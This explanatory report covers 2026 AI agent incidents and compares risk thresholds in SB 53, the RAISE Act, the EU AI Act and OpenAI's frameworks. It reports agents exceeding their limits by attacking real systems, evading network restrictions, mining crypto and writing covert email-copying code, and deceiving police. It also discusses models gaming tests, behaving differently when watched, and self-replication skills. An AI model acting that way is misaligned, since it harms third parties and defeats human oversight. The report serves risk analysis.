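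In May, a Google Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a test, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked some 40 agents for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems and told them never to give up. The problems supposedly came from a test set owned by the research group Epoch AI. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents sent Epoch AI more than 36,000 requests in three hours. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents.

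### How far the incidents go

In most of these cases, agents took unauthorised actions while pursuing a task. The cases show that current agents will sometimes attack real systems and deceive real people without being asked to, and that hundreds of agents can work together on such an attack. A few years ago, almost all the evidence for such behaviour came from simulations.

Two later disclosures fit the pattern less well. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 9 October that its agents had given Philadelphia police a false murder tip and had submitted a federal form despite being told not to. In AISI's test, by contrast, the agents had exceeded a limit that nobody had stated explicitly. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects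 this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but is not sure.

The incidents were probably all deviations on Apollo Research's scale, since people contained them and nobody has reported damage on a national scale. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places three of them at Level 2 of its own scale of loss-of-control risk.

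At least some of the incidents were probably not publicity stunts to show how powerful the new models were, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face was a victim and disclosed the attack itself, and AISI is a government body that had to admit to weaknesses in its own testing. Developers may still exaggerate or play down details that outsiders cannot check.

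The incidents do not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. They also do not show that any model had a lasting goal of its own, or that people could not have stopped it. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert.

### What an extreme outcome would require

AI agents would probably need four things to cause a bounded or strict loss of control by their own actions: lasting independence, resources, resistance to correction, and wide reach. The 2026 agents lacked each of these or had it only in part.

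Lasting independence means agents can keep running after their operators try to shut them down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's computers. Many of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack soon faded. To keep running after a shutdown, an agent would need a copy of its model running somewhere else.

AISI tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power, copying its weights and setting up a new copy. Success rates on these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to AISI's 2025 trends report. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. The tests cover the skills one at a time in simplified settings, whereas a real attempt would need them all in sequence. If an attempt had ten independent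 steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it would succeed only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). An agent could retry failed steps, but each retry might alert somebody. Real companies also check their customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. The models in the 2026 incidents are newer than these results and may do better.

An AI agent could become independent more easily with an open-weight model, because anyone could run one without supervision. The agent would not need to steal the model's weights, but it would start with a less capable model and would still need funding for its computers.

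The evidence that AI agents can acquire substantial resources is weak. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number but failed to get one. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency. The OpenAI agents used some computing capacity that another company's customer had rented. None of these incidents involved anywhere near the resources needed to run many copies of a frontier model for months. Criminals have taken over millions of home computers, but most of those are too weak to run such a model.

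Resistance to correction is harder to judge because experiments on Mythos 5 gave conflicting results. Anthropic found that the model stopped attacking when it received unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, while weaker evidence made little difference. AISI told it plainly that the target was a real person, and it attacked as often as before. The results may differ because the two teams worked from different incidents and worded their evidence differently. Both teams varied what the model knew about its target, and neither tested whether it would obey an operator who ordered it to stop. An early version of another Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, tried to abandon its task and attacked only after it could not, which suggests that some of these agents would have quit if they could.

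Wide reach means access to enough important systems to do damage on a national or global scale. This danger depends more on the people who install the model than on the model itself. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to give AI systems more permissions in more critical places, until a single fault or misaligned goal could cause loss of control. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and think it highly likely that society would eventually face a loss-of-control threat.

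That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because almost anything possible happens eventually. If the yearly chance were a constant 0.1%, it would take almost 700 years for the total chance to reach 50%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the yearly chance, but their practical advice does not depend on it. They recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, which would have limited several of the 2026 incidents.

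### Who expects loss of control, and who does not

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, expect far worse than the 2026 incidents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that loss of control is the default result of building a superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

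1. Developers train AI systems without being able to specify or inspect the goals that result.
2. Training rewards success, so it can produce drives that match what people want during training but not afterwards.
3. Whatever a system's goal, it can usually achieve more of it with more resources and without interference from people.
4. A superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity, so people would get no second chance to correct a mistake.

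They therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

The 2026 incidents give some support to the second step. OpenAI's agents pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI did not want, and Anthropic's models attacked real companies to finish an exercise. The incidents support the third step less, because the agents sought access and computing power only for the task at hand. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence this reckless about an ordinary task would not need ambitions of its own to be dangerous. The fourth step concerns systems that do not exist, so it cannot be tested on today's agents.

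Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, and that humans and other animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which AI did not. This is a good objection to the assumption that a clever machine must want power, but it does not rule out harm from other causes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm without any apparent wish to dominate anyone.

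Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, give a different reason for doubt. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with real power.

Something like this happened in 2026. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but 30% is still high, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. Correction also requires people to notice the failure and survive it, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt would be possible with a superintelligence.

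The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement about loss of control without taking a side. Some experts consider it implausible, others consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserves attention. The report traces the disagreement to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to use that capability, and whether people will deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns the second question. It should make people less confident that training alone will keep agents within bounds, but it has little bearing on superintelligence.

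The answer to the first question may depend on how far AI can speed up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Why there is no base rate

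Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's lead safety researchers, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate is his judgement of arguments like those above. He cannot derive it from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before, because an irreversible loss of control has never happened.

Dividing the number of lesser incidents by the number of tasks agents carried out would give a base rate. Counts of incidents do exist. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes over 300 reports in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. If the two counts are comparable, reports fell by about half between March and June and then recovered,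 which looks more like fluctuation than steady growth.

Nobody has published a matching count of tasks, so the rate of incidents is unknown. Three hundred would be alarming in a million tasks but reassuring in ten billion. Publicity can also raise the number of reports, as it can with cyberattacks. Surveys do not solve these problems. In one by Salt Security, which sells protection for such systems, nearly half the professionals said that an agent had acted without authorisation in the past year, but this included suspected cases.

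Even where the number of runs is known, the rates differ widely. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5's rate in AISI's test was about one in five, almost 5,000 times higher. Most of Anthropic's runs probably had no real internet access, and AISI's task was unusually hard, so neither rate can be applied to an agent that books flights or handles invoices.

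### Models that recognise tests

Controlled tests could measure how often models misbehave if models behaved the same way in tests as in real use. But the International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly distinguish between the two. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests. Running thousands more tests would narrow the margin of error around 0.5% without moving the estimate closer to 5%.

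Tests can also overstate the risk. A model may take harmful actions because it concludes that it is in a simulation and nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was correct. Their 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would act this way in reality. But Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing on the real internet and was wrong, so testers cannot simply discount harmful behaviour when a model gives this reason.

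Making tests more realistic helps until models learn to recognise the new ones. Records of real work avoid this problem because they contain no test. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but many of the transcripts came from tests and training. A similar search of customers' sessions would reveal more about ordinary use, though it would raise privacy concerns and need AI to do most of the reading. Anthropic's first search also relied on AI and missed one of the four incidents.

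## Where laws and company policies draw the line

Lawmakers and AI developers have had to decide in advance which dangers call for special rules, even though there is no base rate for the worst outcomes. Some of their definitions require hundreds of times as much damage as others.

### Definitions of extreme harm

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do at least one of the following:

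- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendment replaced the law's earlier term for extreme harm with "catastrophic risk" and defined it as California does. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the definitions are the same.

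The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without giving figures. The definition (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to products that companies build on it. The Act's general definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines the probability of harm with its severity.

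The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives more detail for companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other dangers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the highest threshold. It reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it complies with the Californian and European rules.

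| Rule | Term | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Main threats covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 in one incident | More than $1 billion of property in one incident | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evasion of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
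| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other risks to health, safety, rights and society |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
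| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion of property in one incident | The EU code's four threats |

California's definition requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a thousand AI-enabled crimes costing $1 million each would not count. The cyber part of the definition also covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, which may exclude more. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, people still made a few important decisions. If a court considered that meaningful oversight, a similar attack would fall outside the cyber part even if it caused $5 billion in damage.

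The law is stricter about information. A developer can disregard the risk from an answer only if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). It therefore cannot excuse dangerous advice because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. Without this rule, each new release could look harmless compared with the last one.

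SB 53 does not ban the release of models above a set level of risk. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds and reduce risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, but a company can comply easily if it promises little.

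### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or other action. Developers prefer such thresholds to direct risk estimates because they can test a model's abilities before release, but not how many people would want to misuse it. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic after an advance in AI ran from 0.15% to 13%. A rule that allowed a release only if that chance was below 1% would be almost impossible to apply to such a range.

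Developers still need to consider risk when they set the threshold. OpenAI uses a threat model to identify which abilities would make severe harm more likely, then sets two levels. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological or chemical threats. "Critical" means it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI compares the help that novices get from a model with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline is fixed, like that of California's rule on information.

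For each model, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set beforehand. If the results are unclear, it can commission expert probing or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of its board oversees them.

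The tests are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible when a mistake could cause serious harm, but it means that a "High" rating may reflect uncertainty rather than a proven ability. The laboratory trial in which novices gained little from high-scoring models is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

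### From High to Critical in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model two days later.

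A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The evidence in OpenAI's announcement included working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Two systems don't amount to "many", so the decision must have depended partly on judgement or unpublished evidence.

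In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August it paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It is hard to assess whether this satisfied the rule, because that depends on when those controls became adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself.

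OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what score would have been too low. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework sets no required level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra decision supports that complaint, although refusals were only one of several protections. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and monitored the model's actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which shows that OpenAI put the precautions into practice.

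Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had reached the first but not the second. This result doesn't show how Opus 5.5 compares with a model that OpenAI rates High, because each company writes its own definitions and chooses its own tests.

Capability thresholds also do not measure whether a model is likely to misuse its abilities. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around network restrictions during training and gained limited internet access. This behaviour, rather than a test score, led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

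Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation. A safety case can cover a model's behaviour and the security of its surroundings as well as its abilities. But OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

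### The evidence dilemma

Thresholds are one response to what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before they have good evidence may waste effort or direct it at the wrong problem, but if they wait, they may act too late.

An invented example shows why better arithmetic does not remove the dilemma. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves a model's marginal risk. The safeguard is worth its cost only if:

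0.5 × marginal risk > $200 million, so marginal risk > $400 million a year

Suppose analysts estimate the marginal risk at $1 billion a year but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The table shows what the safeguard would achieve across that range.

| True marginal risk per year | Damage prevented per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50 million | −$150 million |
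| $400 million | $200 million | None |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $300 million |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $4.8 billion |

A company that opposes the safeguard can cite the first row, and a campaigner who supports it can cite the last. Both figures are within the analysts' range.

However, adopting the safeguard when the risk is $100 million wastes only $150 million a year, while rejecting it when the risk is $10 billion loses $4.8 billion. With only these two possibilities, the safeguard would be worthwhile on average if the higher risk estimate had more than about a 3% chance of being right (150 ÷ 4,950).

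That is a good argument for acting early, but it can justify almost anything if people are free to imagine a large enough loss. Its supporters need some evidence that the higher figure has at least a 3% chance of being right, and evidence that the safeguard works. If it reduced the risk by 5% instead of 50%, the marginal risk would have to exceed $4 billion a year to justify the same cost.

Fast capability tests are valuable even though they settle only part of the question, because they involve little delay. Suppose a two-year study would show for certain which of the two extreme figures was correct. Waiting for it would save $300 million if the risk were low but cost $9.6 billion if it were high. Waiting a month for a test would cost much less.

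Capability thresholds make acting early less burdensome, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued, because the strict requirements apply only if a model needs them. This works best if the company has already built the safeguard. OpenAI's evaluations raised the possibility of a Critical level only after Astra existed, and the company then had to strengthen its security during development.

A safeguard may also be clearly worthwhile for a country but look like a waste of money to the company that has to provide it. In the example, the developer pays the $200 million, but most of the damage would fall on other people.

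### When competitors take less care

Competition makes this problem worse, because a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

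Fortune (2025) summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but that summary omits important conditions. OpenAI reasons that another company's release raises the baseline risk and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If attackers can already get everything they need from a rival's unprotected model, a safeguard that costs OpenAI $200 million a year might prevent only $20 million in damage.

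The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits a race to the bottom. If several companies adopted the same rule, none could become less protective than the least careful developer outside the group, but all could weaken their safeguards almost to that developer's level.

Open-weight models make this a serious weakness, because almost any safeguards are stronger than theirs. Within a year or so of a closed model reaching a threshold, OpenAI may be able to argue that an equivalent model without safeguards exists. The only real obstacle would then be OpenAI's own assessment of whether lowering its safeguards would increase the overall risk.

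That judgement is difficult even for an honest company. A second unprotected model may be cheaper, more reliable or easier to use than the first, and many attackers may lack the equipment or skill to run an open-weight model. The clause would be much safer if an independent body such as AISI had to agree that the overall risk would not rise.

OpenAI's actions in 2026 give some evidence that competition does not always determine what developers do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". It also proposes that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and prove they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. A rule that binds every developer would weaken the case for a clause about competitors.

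OpenAI wants to base these thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. This would be a crude guide to danger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal does not say who would enforce the limits.

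### Serious harm below the threshold

The other weakness is that the damage threshold is too high. "Hundreds of billions" of dollars implies at least $200 billion, twenty times the roughly $10 billion that NotPetya cost. Even the worst-case worm and the national blackout that GovAI studied, at around $100 billion each, would fall short on damage alone. GovAI suggests a threshold of around $10 billion for cyberattacks, which would include all three.

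A cut-off based on severity also ignores probability. Suppose one type of attack would cost $50 billion and has a 4% chance of happening each year, while another would cost $300 billion and has a 0.5% chance. The first has a higher expected cost ($2 billion a year against $1.5 billion), but only the second counts as severe harm.

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards address many lesser harms. This is a reasonable way to organise a company's work, and the bar is less restrictive than it looks. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI does not have to show that any single attack would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

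The definition has more effect on which dangers OpenAI tracks. To be tracked, a danger must be severe, plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because persuasion did not meet these criteria. It argued that the problem needs solutions across society, and continued to ban political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations. A slow loss of public trust would probably not meet the criteria either, however much damage it eventually did.

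OpenAI's own definition had excluded harmful manipulation, but the company now assesses this danger under its newer governance framework because the EU's code requires it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Lower thresholds also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer networks. If every model that could contribute to a $1 billion loss needed the same protections, many more users would face such interruptions. The right threshold therefore depends on what the law or policy requires when a model reaches it. A $1 billion threshold is reasonable for California because its law mostly requires companies to assess risks and publish what they do about them, which is far less burdensome than halting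 development.
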